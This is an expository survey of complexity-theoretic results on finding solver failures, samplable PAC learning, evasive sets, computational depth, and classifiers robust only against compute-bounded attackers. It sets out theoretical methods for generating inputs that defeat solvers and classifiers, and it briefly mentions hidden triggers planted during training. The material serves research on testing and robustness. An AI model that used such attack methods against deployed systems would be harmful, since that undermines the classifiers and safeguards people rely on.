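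Neither constant is a natural limit. For deterministic solvers, Gutfreund and colleagues observe that six fixed programs could each output one of the six candidates, and at least one of them must produce a failure with certainty at infinitely many lengths. For randomized solvers, *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (Vereshchagin, 2011) raised the error rate to just under 1/3. Its generator may output formulas of varying length and favours those on which repeated runs of the solver disagree most. Whether the rate can reach 1/2, which a solver gets by tossing a coin, was left open.

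### What remains of the gain

For SAT, withstanding every efficient generator is no easier than never failing. An efficient solver that fails at infinitely many input lengths also fails often on instances from some efficient generator, so limiting the test to failures that efficient generators can find excludes almost no failures.

This doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then an efficient and perfect SAT solver exists, and a generator can use it to search for a formula that the tested solver gets wrong. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that P versus NP is still open, even after OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT in October 2026. 3-SAT is a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of three-part conditions.

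The objection applies beyond SAT. An efficient translation from SAT to another NP-complete problem turns a generator of misjudged formulas into a generator of misjudged timetabling or delivery-routing problems. In *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) extend the result to classes of problems whose yes answers may have no short proofs, such as PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They call a program that finds an algorithm's failures a refuter.

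For PSPACE, they use problems in which the right answer for an input follows from the right answers for shorter inputs. The refuter searches for the shortest input on which the algorithm's answer disagrees with what its answers on shorter inputs imply. Those shorter answers are all correct, since they agree with one another down to the shortest inputs, so the algorithm must be wrong on this input. If the algorithm is too poor to help find this input, that also exposes a failure, much as it does for SAT.

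But for some hard problems, a system can fail on inputs that efficient generators can't find. One example from Chen and colleagues is deciding whether a string is incompressible, meaning that no program more than one bit shorter than the string can print it within a certain time limit, which is longer than any polynomial. A program that always answers no is wrong about more than half of all strings, because there are too few short programs to print even half of them. Yet a deterministic polynomial-time generator can't produce a long incompressible string, because the generator's code, together with the required length, is a short program that prints its output.

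This example is of little use to a tester, because real processes contain plenty of noise, and a generator with access to random bits can output them and will usually produce an incompressible string. Chen and colleagues have a stronger result that covers randomized generators. Assuming a conjecture about exponential-time computation, there is an NP problem outside P for which no efficient randomized generator can find, with probability at least 2/3 at infinitely many lengths, an input that defeats the program that always answers yes. The gain from bounding the adversary therefore remains for some hard problems, depending on whether a problem has enough internal structure for a solver's answers to reveal its mistakes.

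### The generator needs more time than the solver

The generator in the proof has to run B on a formula that describes B's own computation. If B takes up to n^a steps on a formula of length n, then Φ_n has at least roughly n^a symbols, and B may take (n^a)^a = n^(a²) steps on it. When a is a constant, this is still polynomial, so the generator counts as efficient under the theorem. If computation is instead limited to a fixed number of steps, n^(a²) may be too many even when n^a is not.

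Suppose n = 100 and a machine performs a billion steps a second. If a = 2, one call to B on Φ_n takes up to 10^8 steps, or a tenth of a second. S may need two calls for each of up to 10,000 variables, so the whole search takes about half an hour. If a = 4, B needs only a tenth of a second for a 100-symbol formula, but a single call on Φ_n may take 10^32 steps, about thirty thousand times as many as a billion such machines could perform in a century. No realistic attacker could then use the theorem's method. This doesn't show that the solver is safe, because there may be much faster ways to find a failure.

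The theorem also guarantees failures only at infinitely many lengths, without identifying those lengths. A real solver accepts inputs up to some maximum length, and all the guaranteed failures could be longer than that. Vereshchagin proves that the generator produces a failure for every n, but only by assuming that every efficient solver fails on some input whose length is between n and some fixed power of n.

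Gutfreund and colleagues regard the fundamental difference between the pseudo-classes and Levin's setting as being that generators in the pseudo-classes can simulate the solver. In Levin's setting, the sampler is fixed first, and a solver may run longer than the sampler. This raises the question of what happens to the pseudo-class requirement when the generators have less time than the solver.

Suppose every generator is limited to n³ steps. A master generator can pick a program at random from an endless list, with each program given a fixed probability, and run it for n³ steps. This master generator is efficient, so in Heuristica some efficient solver does well on its outputs, with an error rate that can be made to shrink as n grows. Because each program supplies a fixed share of those outputs, the solver must also do well on each program once n is large enough. One solver therefore covers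 every generator within the limit, although it may need n^10 steps, and a generator with enough time to simulate the solver could still defeat it. The real world is probably not Heuristica, but the argument shows that the theorem's conclusion depends on letting the generator run longer than the solver, which a threat model doesn't have to allow.

### One distribution that defeats every solver

So far, each solver has had its own generator. A tester would prefer one public generator that exposes any imperfect solver, because it could serve as a permanent benchmark. Gutfreund and colleagues show that such a generator exists if NP ≠ RP and the generator is allowed to run for slightly more than polynomial time.

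Their construction also picks programs from a list. Let s(n) be any function that grows without limit, however slowly. To produce an input of length n, the generator picks one of the first 3s(n)/100 programs at random, runs it for slightly more than polynomial time, and outputs the result, cut or padded to length n. By the theorem, for any efficient solver there is a program that makes it err at least 3% of the time. That program has a fixed place on the list, so for large enough n the generator can pick it and has time to finish running it. When s(n) = 1,000, for example, the generator chooses among 30 programs, so it picks that one with probability 1/30, and the solver errs with probability at least 1/30 × 3/100 = 1/1,000.

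A "slightly more than polynomial" running time can be very close to polynomial. For example, n^(log log n) eventually outgrows every polynomial, but with logarithms to base 2, its exponent doesn't reach 5 until n is about four billion.

Although the theorem covers all solvers, this generator would be useless as an actual benchmark because testing any one solver with it would give practically no information about that solver. The program that defeats a particular solver has to contain that solver's code. If the code is 10,000 bits long, the program is somewhere around position 2^10,000 on a list ordered by length, so the generator would almost never pick it.

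In *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) keep the generator within polynomial time by limiting how long the solvers can run. For any polynomial t, they construct one sampler whose formulas defeat every solver that searches for satisfying assignments in time t(n). The sampler succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/t(n) for infinitely many values of n, but it may need more time than the solvers it defeats.

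Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, or the similar assumption NP ⊄ BPP, implies that there is a single polynomial-time generator that is hard for all polynomial-time solvers. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, call turning worst-case hardness into average-case hardness for NP a central problem of the field. Part of the difficulty, as Bogdanov and Trevisan explain, is that under standard assumptions no proof can work by querying an arbitrary average-case solver with a list of questions fixed in advance and using the answers to solve an NP-complete problem on every input. Gutfreund and colleagues avoid this obstacle for their weaker claim because their procedure uses the solver's code.

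Hirahara and Ajtai have made partial progress. Goldberg and colleagues cite Hirahara's theorem about the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes that extends NP by allowing alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. If all problems in the hierarchy are easy on average, then all of them can be solved on every input in time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is only slightly faster than exponential time. Ajtai obtained a fixed hard distribution from the worst-case hardness of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. But Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that all known reductions of this kind start from problems in both NP and coNP, meaning that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. Few researchers expect such problems to be NP-complete.

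### Why the proof doesn't carry over to most learned systems

The generator needs the solver's code, but this requirement gives a classifier little protection. Threat models usually assume that attackers know the code, and Gutfreund and colleagues report that Atserias later found a way to generate hard instances for small circuits by querying them, without seeing their descriptions.

The need to know the correct answers is a bigger obstacle. Even for SAT, the original procedure outputs up to three formulas without identifying which one the solver misjudges. Adam Smith suggested looking for what Gutfreund and colleagues call a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs a satisfiable formula the solver rejects, together with a satisfying assignment as proof. This is hard when the solver rejects Φ_n, because the tester then has a misjudged formula but no satisfying assignment for it.

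Bogdanov and colleagues solved this by changing the formulas. Once the solver has failed at some length, their formulas for greater lengths remain satisfiable until the solver finds a satisfying assignment or the lengths become great enough for the procedure to build one from the smaller formulas. If the solver finds the assignment, it reveals an earlier failure along with its proof. The result is a mechanical test that produces certified failures of a SAT solver.

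Nothing comparable exists for photographs. A tester would need a formal definition of a photograph of a cat to write "there is a photograph of a cat that this classifier calls a dog" as a formula. If such a definition existed and a computer could evaluate it quickly, nobody would need to train the classifier. A classifier also can't help with the search the way a SAT solver does, because it accepts images, not statements about its own behaviour.

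Some learned systems have the kind of structure that the proof uses. A chess position is winning for the player to move exactly when some move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. If a neural network labels a position winning but labels none of the resulting positions losing for the opponent, the tester knows that at least one label is wrong, even without knowing who should win. This works because the chain of positions ends in checkmate or a draw, which anyone can recognize, just as the chain of formulas in SAT ends in formulas with no variables left.

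An image classifier can also be tested for consistency, for example by checking that it gives a photograph and its mirror image the same label. But it could label a cat as a dog in both, and no sequence of simpler photographs leads to one whose label a computer can verify. Passing such checks doesn't imply that the labels are correct, so the argument showing that every imperfect SAT solver can be caught doesn't apply.

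If a tester has a quick formal check for failure, "this system fails on some input of length n" is an NP statement, and the tester can give it to a SAT solver. The search may still be infeasible, for example when the failures are hidden behind a one-way function. The theorem doesn't help here, because it gives a way to find failures of the SAT solver, not of the system being tested.

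## What learners gain when inputs must be efficiently generated

For satisfiability, Gutfreund and colleagues showed that limiting the generator's computation rules out almost none of a solver's failures. A learner is in a better position than a fixed solver because it sees examples from the generator before the test. On some tasks, limiting the generator reduces the number of examples a learner needs from quadrillions to millions.

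### Samplable PAC learning

A concept class is a set of rules that each label every n-bit input 0 or 1. A standard PAC learner knows the class but not which rule f in it produces the labels. In the version that Blanc and colleagues use, the learner must reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 2/3, for every f in the class and every distribution D of inputs.

Samplable PAC learning changes only the last condition. The learner still doesn't know D, but D must be a samplable distribution or, where the bound is a number s, a size-s distribution.

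Besides Levin's argument that real inputs come from efficient processes, Blanc and colleagues give a practical reason to require that inputs be efficiently generated. If drawing a single example takes an infeasible amount of computation, so does collecting the training data, however fast the learner is. Many researchers instead assume one particular distribution, usually the uniform one, but uniform inputs lack the correlations between features found in real data. Samplable PAC learning lies between allowing every distribution and assuming a single one.

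### Hard learning problems and cryptography

Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993), in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*, first studied learning when inputs must be efficiently generated. They also let an efficient generator choose the rule to be learned, so the learner only has to do well on typical rules. They proved that if no efficient learner can get its error rate below some fixed 1/q(n), where q is a polynomial, then one-way functions exist.

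The proof turns the learning problem itself into a one-way function. The function uses some of its random bits to generate a rule f and the rest to generate m inputs. It then outputs the inputs and their labels:

(x₁, …, x_m, f(x₁), …, f(x_m)).

The one-way function has to generate both the rule and the inputs itself, so both must come from efficient processes. Inverting the function means finding a rule that gives the same labels to those inputs. With enough examples, a rule that fits them all is almost certainly accurate on new inputs, so anyone who could invert the function could learn the class. For example, if 1,000 bits are enough to describe any rule in the class, then with about 70,000 examples it is very unlikely that any rule with an error rate above 1% fits them all.

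One-way functions also make learning hard. Cryptographers can use them to build pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm that doesn't have the secret key. An efficient learner can't predict new outputs better than chance, because doing so would distinguish them from random ones. This holds even on uniformly random inputs, which are trivial to generate. So if one-way functions exist, requiring inputs to be efficiently generated doesn't make every efficiently computable rule learnable.

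Blum and colleagues build an encryption scheme from classes of rules that no efficient learner can predict noticeably better than guessing. The sender and receiver share a secret rule f from such a class. To send a bit, the sender transmits a random input that f labels with that bit. An eavesdropper who could decode new messages after seeing some old ones decoded would have learned to predict f.

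*Learning with distributional inverters* (2021) uses the connection in the opposite direction, to obtain learning algorithms. A generator's random bits are uniform even when its outputs aren't, so a learner that can recover those bits for each example can use methods designed for uniform inputs. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can invert every generator. The gain Blanc and colleagues found doesn't require inversion.

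### Evasive sets

The usual measure of how many examples a learner needs for a class of rules is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, a class has VC dimension at least 3 if, for some three inputs, it contains a rule for each of the eight possible labellings. The labels of some inputs in such a set don't help predict the others, so a learner has to see most of them. In standard PAC learning, the number of examples needed therefore grows at least in proportion to the VC dimension.

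That lower bound relies on a distribution concentrated on the set in question, and Blanc and colleagues observe that such a distribution may be infeasible to sample from. To exploit this, they build a class from a set H of n-bit inputs. The class contains every rule that answers 0 outside H, with any labels inside it, so its VC dimension is the size of H. If H is huge but efficient generators almost never output a member, a learner can answer 0 to everything and rarely be wrong.

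Since even a small circuit can memorize a member of H, the definition of an evasive set disregards a limited number of inputs. A distribution D (ε, k)-misses H if there is a set H* of k inputs such that

Pr[x is in H but not in H*] < ε, with x drawn from D.

A set H (ε, k)-evades size-s distributions if every size-s distribution (ε, k)-misses it. Suppose a generator outputs one of 100 stored members of H 90% of the time and a uniformly random string the rest of the time. A uniformly random string is almost never in H, so the generator (ε, 100)-misses H for a tiny ε, even though about 90% of its outputs are in H.

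Blanc and colleagues prove that large evasive sets exist by choosing H at random:

1. Put each n-bit string into H independently with probability 2δ, where δ is small. With reasonable probability, H has at least δ2^n members.
2. Take any single distribution D, and set aside every input to which D gives probability 1/k or more. There are at most k of these. Each remaining input adds at most 1/k to the probability of hitting H, and together they add at most 2δ on average. If ε is at least 4δ, the chance that they add up to ε or more is at most e^(−εk/6).
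3. There are at most s^(O(s)) circuits of size s when s is at least n. If k is a large enough constant times (s log s)/ε, then the chance that even one of them hits H too often is small. Some choice of H therefore evades all of them.

The bound e^(−εk/6) holds for every distribution, including those no computer could sample from. The limit on circuit size matters only because it leaves few generators to consider.

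### A learner that only memorizes

The learner for this class stores its training examples. If a new input matches a stored one, the learner outputs the stored label, and otherwise it outputs 0. It can be wrong only on members of H outside its training examples.

Suppose H (ε, k)-evades size-s distributions and the learner draws m examples. Members of H outside H* contribute less than ε to the learner's expected error. A member of H* with probability p contributes at most p(1 − p)^m, since the learner errs on it only if none of the m examples included it. This is at most 1/(em), where e ≈ 2.718, because an input likely enough to add much to the error has probably been seen already. Together, the k members of H* contribute at most k/(em). With m = k/ε, the expected error is below about 1.4ε.

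Putting in k ≈ (s log s)/ε gives the main theorem. For any δ ≥ 2^-n, there is a class with VC dimension at least δ2^n that a learner can learn to error O(ε) on every size-s distribution from

O((s log s)/ε²) examples,

for all s ≥ n and ε ≥ 4δ. The running time is n times this number, again up to a constant.

With n = 100, δ = 2^-50, s = 10^4 and ε = 0.1, the VC dimension is at least 2^50, or about 10^15. Using logarithms to base 2, s log s is about 133,000, so under the restriction the learner needs about 13 million examples, up to constants. The standard model also allows a distribution that puts probability 0.2 on one member of H and spreads 0.8 evenly over the rest. A learner can only guess the labels of members it hasn't seen, so an error rate of 10% requires seeing about three quarters of H, which takes about 2 × 10^15 draws. Even if the hidden constants multiplied the 13 million by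 a thousand, the restriction would still reduce the number of examples by a factor of more than 100,000.

The saving shrinks as generators get larger. A generator with a million gates raises the number of examples to about two billion, and one with around 300 billion gates raises it to 2^50. A language model with a trillion parameters, treated as a circuit, has even more gates, but its inputs are also far longer than 100 bits, so H can be much larger.

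A virus scanner that flags only files on a list of known malware works like this learner. It does well if attackers can only send copies of a limited stock of files. But malware authors can write programs that keep producing new variants, so malicious files aren't an evasive set. The theorem helps only when the default answer is right on nearly everything new that generators can produce.

### Rules that small circuits can compute

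H is a random set and its labels are arbitrary, so most rules in this class need exponentially large circuits. Any real source of labels, such as a person or a program, presumably has to compute them efficiently. Blanc and colleagues therefore looked for a similar gap among rules that polynomial-size circuits can compute. Such classes have at most polynomial VC dimension, so a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn them, and any difficulty must be computational. No one can currently prove such a gap without assumptions, because if RP = NP, standard PAC learners can learn all these classes efficiently.

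The construction uses a pseudorandom function inside H and answers 0 outside it. It relies on two assumptions. One is that one-way functions exist. The other is a new conjecture that explicit evasive sets exist, meaning sets with these properties:

- A polynomial-size circuit can check whether an input belongs to the set.
- The set has more than polynomially many members.
- For some constant c, it (1/s, s^c)-evades size-s distributions for every polynomial s.

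Under these assumptions, the memorizing learner succeeds in polynomial time on every samplable distribution. In the standard model, D may be uniform over H, in which case no polynomial-time learner can predict the pseudorandom labels.

The conjecture is strong. It covers circuits, so it rules out small generators even if nobody could find them. It also implies P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient generator could sample nearly uniformly from any set whose membership is easy to check.

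Blanc and colleagues support the conjecture by proving that it holds relative to a random oracle, an imaginary public function with random outputs that every algorithm can query. Their H contains the inputs x for which the oracle answers 1 to each of about n/2 questions about x. Checking an input is quick, but only about one string in 2^(n/2) qualifies, and trial and error is the only way to find one. With n = 100, that takes about 10^15 attempts. The earlier example, with 2^50 failing inputs hidden behind a one-way function, has the same structure. One-way functions also exist relative to a random oracle, so the whole separation between standard and samplable PAC learning holds there without further assumptions. This makes the conjecture plausible for functions without exploitable structure, but doesn't prove it for any function that a real computer can run.

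*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) contains an earlier, implicit separation that uses an oracle. At each input length, the oracle has a secret string z and a sparse set of about 2^(n/2) inputs with random labels. Anyone who knows z can look up the labels, but a learner that sees only examples can neither find z nor predict new labels. Efficient generators can't produce inputs from the set, so learning is hard only when the inputs come from a distribution that can't be sampled efficiently.

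Xiao's oracle also answers any question in PSPACE, which makes every function easy to invert. Blanc and colleagues point out that we can therefore learn little from it about a world in which one-way functions probably exist. Xiao used it for a different purpose, to show that standard proof techniques can't extend a result about samplable inputs to unsamplable ones. Xiao's result is that if learning to label samplable inputs is hard, then so is learning to generate new examples like the ones in a sample.

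### When the bound is slightly wrong

In the first class that Blanc and colleagues construct, the number of examples needed for learning rises gradually with the size of the generator. They also construct classes where it jumps. For every s ≥ n, there is a class for which a learner needs only O((s log s)/ε²) examples on distributions of size s, but exponentially many on some distribution of size about s·n·log s.

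The jump comes from defining H with a polynomial instead of choosing it completely at random. The polynomial has about s log s random coefficients, and its value at i is the i-th member of H. Any s log s of these values behave like independent random strings, up to constants, which is enough for the counting argument to work against generators with s gates. But a circuit of size about s·n·log s can store all the coefficients, each n bits long, compute any member of H, and sample uniformly from the whole set.

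With n = 100 and s = 10^4, the larger generator has about 13 million gates, 1,300 times as many as the smaller one. H can have 2^49 members, so the number of examples needed rises from about 13 million to more than 10^14, again up to constants. A memorizing learner that stopped after 13 million examples would have seen almost none of H, so it would be wrong about half the time if the labels were random.

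A similar jump occurs for rules that small circuits can compute, and it requires only one-way functions, not the conjecture about evasive sets. The larger generator draws random strings until one belongs to H, which multiplies its size by about 1/δ. If H contains 1% of all strings, the generator needs about 100 attempts.

A serious objection to relying on a compute bound is that nobody can estimate the computing power behind a system's inputs to within a factor of 1,300, and an underestimate of that size can make the guarantee worthless. A safety margin helps when the number of examples needed rises gradually with the generator's size, since preparing for generators 1,300 times larger then takes a few thousand times as many examples. But if that number jumps within the margin, no feasible number of examples is enough. Blanc and colleagues leave open what quantity plays the role of VC dimension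 for samplable distributions, so there is no general way to tell in advance whether a task has such a jump.

The objection is weaker if the generator stays the same, because a tester can hold back some examples from training and check the learned rule on them. A few hundred would reveal an error rate near 50%. The classes with a jump are also artificial, and nothing indicates that ordinary tasks behave this way. The danger is greater when a more powerful generator takes over after testing ends.

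### A generator that changes after training

Like standard PAC learning, samplable PAC learning guarantees accuracy only on the distribution the training examples came from, so it is much weaker than bounded-adversary robustness.

The memorizing learner shows how large the difference is. After training, it mislabels every unseen member of H whose correct label is 1. A circuit of about 100 gates can store one such input and output it every time, making the error rate 100%. That is a hundredth of the example's bound of 10^4 gates, so a larger safety margin wouldn't have helped.

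In online learning, the learner keeps training as inputs arrive. In each round, an adversary presents an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct label, which must be consistent with a single rule in the class across all rounds. Blanc and colleagues limit the adversary to a circuit of size s that runs once per round, stores information between rounds and receives the learner's previous answer. They construct a class for which an unbounded adversary can force any learner to make at least 2^n/2 mistakes, while an adversary of size s can force only O(s log s).

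The learner again answers 0 unless it has stored the input with label 1. The learner and the adversary's circuit are both deterministic, so together they produce a fixed sequence of inputs and labels. Let T be the set of inputs that the adversary ever labels 1. The adversary obeys the rules only if all of T lies in H. When H contains each string with probability 1/2, this happens with probability 2^(−|T|). There are few enough circuits of size s that, for most choices of H, none can label more than about s log s different inputs 1 without breaking the rules. The learner makes at most one mistake on each of these inputs.

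With n = 100 and s = 10^4, limiting the adversary reduces the number of mistakes from at least 2^99 to about 133,000, up to constants. Storing that many inputs takes less than two megabytes. The result is as sensitive to the bound as before, because for other classes an adversary larger by a factor of log s times a polynomial in n can force 2^n/4 mistakes.

Blanc and colleagues also prove a version for rules that polynomial-size circuits can compute, assuming that one-way functions exist and that an online form of their conjecture holds. In this version, a single adversary can keep the mistake rate of every polynomial-time learner at 1% or more. However, a learner can get its mistake rate against any efficient adversary below any chosen ε after a number of rounds polynomial in s/ε.

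The online guarantee depends on the learner seeing the correct label after every round. A mail filter gets some of this feedback when users report spam, but many mistakes go unreported. The guarantee also allows every first mistake, which is acceptable for spam but not when a single mistake can do serious harm.

### Inputs that take a long time to unfold

Evasiveness, as discussed so far, is a property of whole sets. In *Worst-Case Running Times for Average-Case Algorithms*, Antunes and Fortnow (2009) describe the individual inputs that an algorithm can handle badly if it only has to do well on samplable distributions. Their theorem is about running time rather than correctness, but a tester can count any answer that takes too long as a failure.

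Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, however long it takes. Let K^p(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within p(|x|) steps, where p is a polynomial and |x| is the length of x. The difference K^p(x) − K(x) is the computational depth of x. Under an assumption described below, the following statements are equivalent for any algorithm A:

- A runs in polynomial time on average under every samplable distribution.
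- For every polynomial p, the running time of A on every input x is at most 2^(O(K^p(x) − K(x) + log|x|)).

A string of a million zeros has almost no depth, since a short program prints it quickly. A typical string of a million random bits isn't deep either, because even a slow program has to contain practically all of it. For such inputs, the bound reduces to 2^(O(log|x|)), which is polynomial in |x|. The algorithm A may be slow only on deep inputs, which have short descriptions that take a long time to expand into the full string.

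The first million-bit formula that a given SAT solver gets wrong could be a deep input. If the solver's code is 10,000 bits long, a program only slightly longer can search for the formula, but the search may take exponential time. The shortest program that produces the formula quickly might have to contain most of its million bits. In that case the depth is close to a million, and the theorem puts no useful limit on the running time.

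Depth is closely related to how many attempts a search takes. In the earlier example with 2^50 failures hidden behind a one-way function, a slow program can identify a failing input by its position in the list of all failing inputs. This takes about 50 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the function and the pattern. A fast program presumably needs nearly all 100 bits. The depth is then about 50, and finding a failure takes about 2^50 attempts.

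The theorem uses the distribution that gives each x weight 2^(−K^p(x)). An efficient generator can approximate this by picking a random short program, running it for p(|x|) steps and printing the result. Conversely, Antunes and Fortnow show that, under their assumption, these weights match the probabilities of any samplable distribution up to a polynomial factor, for a suitable p. An algorithm that is fast on average under these weights for every p is therefore fast on average under every samplable distribution.

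The formula then follows from Levin's definition. An algorithm with running time T(x) is polynomial on average if, for some constant c, the sum over all x of

(weight of x) × T(x)^(1/c) / |x|

is finite. If T(x) is at most 2^(c(K^p(x) − K(x) + log|x|)), then each term in the sum is at most 2^(−K(x)). These quantities add up to at most 1, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another. For the converse, Levin's condition implies that the inputs on which A is very slow have little total weight. A slow program can list them and pick one out using fewer bits than a fast program would need, so these inputs must be deep.

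The assumption is that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved in subexponential space, even by a method that only has to work at infinitely many input lengths. An earlier version, *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (2005), instead assumes that some exponential-time problem requires exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits have special gates for certain problems beyond NP. Either assumption lets us replace a generator's random bits with a short list of carefully chosen ones, so that each likely output has a short, fast program. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) calls the assumption plausible. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a version that replaces depth with a measure based on programs that can use random bits, and this version needs no such assumption.

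Testers can't use the theorem to recognize inputs they can ignore, because no algorithm can compute K(x) in general. The theorem applies only to generators that are single programs for all input lengths, not to circuits, which can store a deep input as advice. And someone who plants a hidden trigger during training knows the failing input from the start, however deep it is.

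## Classifiers that are safe only from attackers with limited compute

The attackers discussed so far could submit any input they could compute. If they are also limited to making small changes to a natural input, a classifier can be safe even when almost every input has a harmful small change, as long as attackers don't have enough compute to find it. Under cryptographic assumptions, such classifiers exist for some specially constructed tasks. For other tasks, a fast attack always works.

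### The robustness game

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define this kind of safety as a game between a challenger, who runs the classifier, and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws labelled examples from a distribution D and trains a classifier h on them.
2. The challenger draws a fresh input x with correct label y from D and gives both to the attacker.
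3. The attacker may submit inputs to h, see its answers and draw more examples from D, and then outputs an input x′.

The attacker wins if x′ differs from x in at most b bits and h gives x′ a label other than y. The classifier h may instead abstain, which means reporting that the input was tampered with. If h abstains on an altered input, the attacker loses. If h abstains on the original x, the attacker can win by returning x unchanged. Without this rule, a classifier that always abstained would never lose.

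A classifier h is computationally robust with risk R if no attacker of polynomial size wins with probability more than negligibly above R. R can't be lower than the ordinary error rate, because an attacker can always return the input x unaltered and win whenever h misclassifies it.

Garg and colleagues point out that a claim of computational robustness is falsifiable if the learner and the sampler for D are efficient, because anyone with a working attack can demonstrate it by playing the game and winning more often than the claim allows. Failed attacks prove much less. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the usual measurement for image classifiers, which counts an input as safe if a set of strong attacks all fail on it. This measurement can't distinguish a classifier for which no harmful alterations exist from one for which they exist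 but are too hard to find.

Showing that every efficient attacker fails requires a proof. *Formalization of security* (2026) explains that cryptographers usually show how to turn any attacker into a solver for a problem they assume is hard, so the attacker can't win often unless the solver succeeds often.

### Signed inputs

Garg and colleagues use forging digital signatures as the hard problem. A signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check whether a signature matches a message, but no efficient attacker can sign a new message without the signing key, even after seeing other signed messages.

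The construction starts with any classifier h that has a low error rate but is vulnerable to small alterations of its input. It then changes the task by attaching a signature to every input. The new classifier checks the signature, gives h's label if the signature is valid, and abstains otherwise.

Garg and colleagues create a new pair of signing and verification keys for each input and include the verification key in the input. If all inputs shared one signing key, the learner would have to get the verification key from somewhere other than the examples, and nobody without the signing key could generate examples. To prevent an attacker from substituting a different verification key, they store the key in an error-correcting code, which lets a decoder recover it even after many of the encoded bits have changed.

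Suppose the inputs are black-and-white images of 10,000 pixels, one bit each. The classifier h mislabels 1% of natural images, but for 90% of them there is some change of at most ten pixels that makes h wrong. Each image comes with a 512-bit signature and a verification key encoded in another 10,000 bits, from which the decoder can correct up to 1,000 wrong bits. The attacker may change 1,000 bits in total, and has these options:

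- Change only the signature. The classifier then either abstains or gives the same label as before.
- Change ten pixels. The old signature no longer matches, so the classifier abstains unless the attacker can forge a new one.
- Change the pixels and substitute a key whose signing key the attacker knows. The decoder corrects the changes and recovers the original key, so the attacker's signature fails.

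An efficient attacker therefore wins only on the 1% of images that h already gets wrong, apart from a negligible chance of forging a signature. An unbounded attacker can change the ten pixels and try every possible signature until one is valid. This attack changes at most 522 bits and wins 90% of the time. If forging a signature takes 2^128 steps, no realistic attacker can do it.

The classifier contains no secrets, so the attacker gains nothing from reading its code. The general theorem requires signatures much shorter than the input, which exist if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

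The game doesn't penalize the classifier for abstaining, but an attacker who flips a single pixel can make it abstain every time, which is a serious failure if it has to read a traffic sign for a moving car. Garg and colleagues therefore construct another task on which the classifier always answers. Each input contains a message, a verification key and n copies of a short string. The message and key are encoded with error-correcting codes. The correct label is 1 if the string is a valid signature of the message and 0 if it isn't. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

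An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which exceeds the limit on changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires replacing just one copy, but the replacement must be a forged signature. Efficient attackers therefore almost never win. An unbounded attacker wins whenever the correct label is 0, which is half the time, so under that attack the classifier is no more accurate than a coin toss. The drawback is that the task consists only of checking signatures, whereas the version with abstention can start from any task.

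Limiting the attacker's computation may also allow smaller models. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* builds on this work to construct a task where robustness to bounded attackers requires fewer parameters than robustness to unbounded ones.

### The gap requires problems that are hard on average

In the example based on digital signatures, limiting the attacker's computation reduces the attack's success rate from 90% to 1%. Garg and colleagues prove that a gap like this can exist only if some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution.

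Suppose D is samplable, efficient attackers win with probability at most α, and unbounded attackers win with probability at least β, where β is noticeably larger than α. A generator can then run the challenger's steps in the game and use the Cook–Levin theorem to write the statement "some x′ within b bits of x makes h give a wrong label" as a formula. The formula is satisfiable with probability at least β. Any satisfying assignment contains a winning x′, so an efficient algorithm can find a satisfying assignment with probability at most α.

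The generator can widen this gap by combining formulas. With α = 1% and β = 90%, it can produce a batch of 1,000 formulas and require solutions to at least 455 of them. About 900 are satisfiable, so enough solutions almost certainly exist. An efficient solver that worked on each formula separately would solve only about ten. An efficient solver might do better by working on them together, but Garg and colleagues show that it still fails noticeably often, and that requiring solutions to many such batches at once makes its chance of success negligible.

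In Heuristica, Impagliazzo's hypothetical world where NP problems are easy on average, an efficient attacker can find a harmful alteration almost whenever one exists, so limits on compute give no protection. Whether they give protection in Pessiland, where NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist, is unknown. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between what bounded and unbounded attackers can do would imply that one-way functions exist.

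Worst-case hardness isn't enough to make a classifier safe. Marro and Lombardi's *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* proves that attacking classifiers built from ReLUs, a standard component of neural networks, is NP-hard. Some combinations of network and input are therefore probably hard to attack, but the ones that arise in practice may still be easy. The paper also proves that training such a classifier to be robust is harder still, because the trainer has to find weights that work against every allowed alteration. Marro and Lombardi give this as a reason attackers so often defeat proposed defences.

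### A fast attack when the bits are independent

In a product distribution, each coordinate of an input takes its value independently of the others. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, prove that limiting an attacker's compute gives little protection for such inputs. If a classifier errs on a constant fraction of them, a polynomial-time attacker can raise the error rate to nearly 100% by changing on the order of √n of the n coordinates (√n is 100 when n = 10,000). They count an attack as successful when the classifier's label for the changed input differs from the correct label for that changed input, rather than for the original. For photographs, the two correct labels are usually the same, since changing a few pixels doesn't change what a picture shows.

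Small changes are enough because of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that isn't too improbable lies close to almost every point. Suppose a classifier fails on 10,000-bit strings that contain at least 5,064 ones, which make up about 10% of all strings. Most strings have between about 4,900 and 5,100 ones, so an attacker typically needs to change about 64 zeros to ones.

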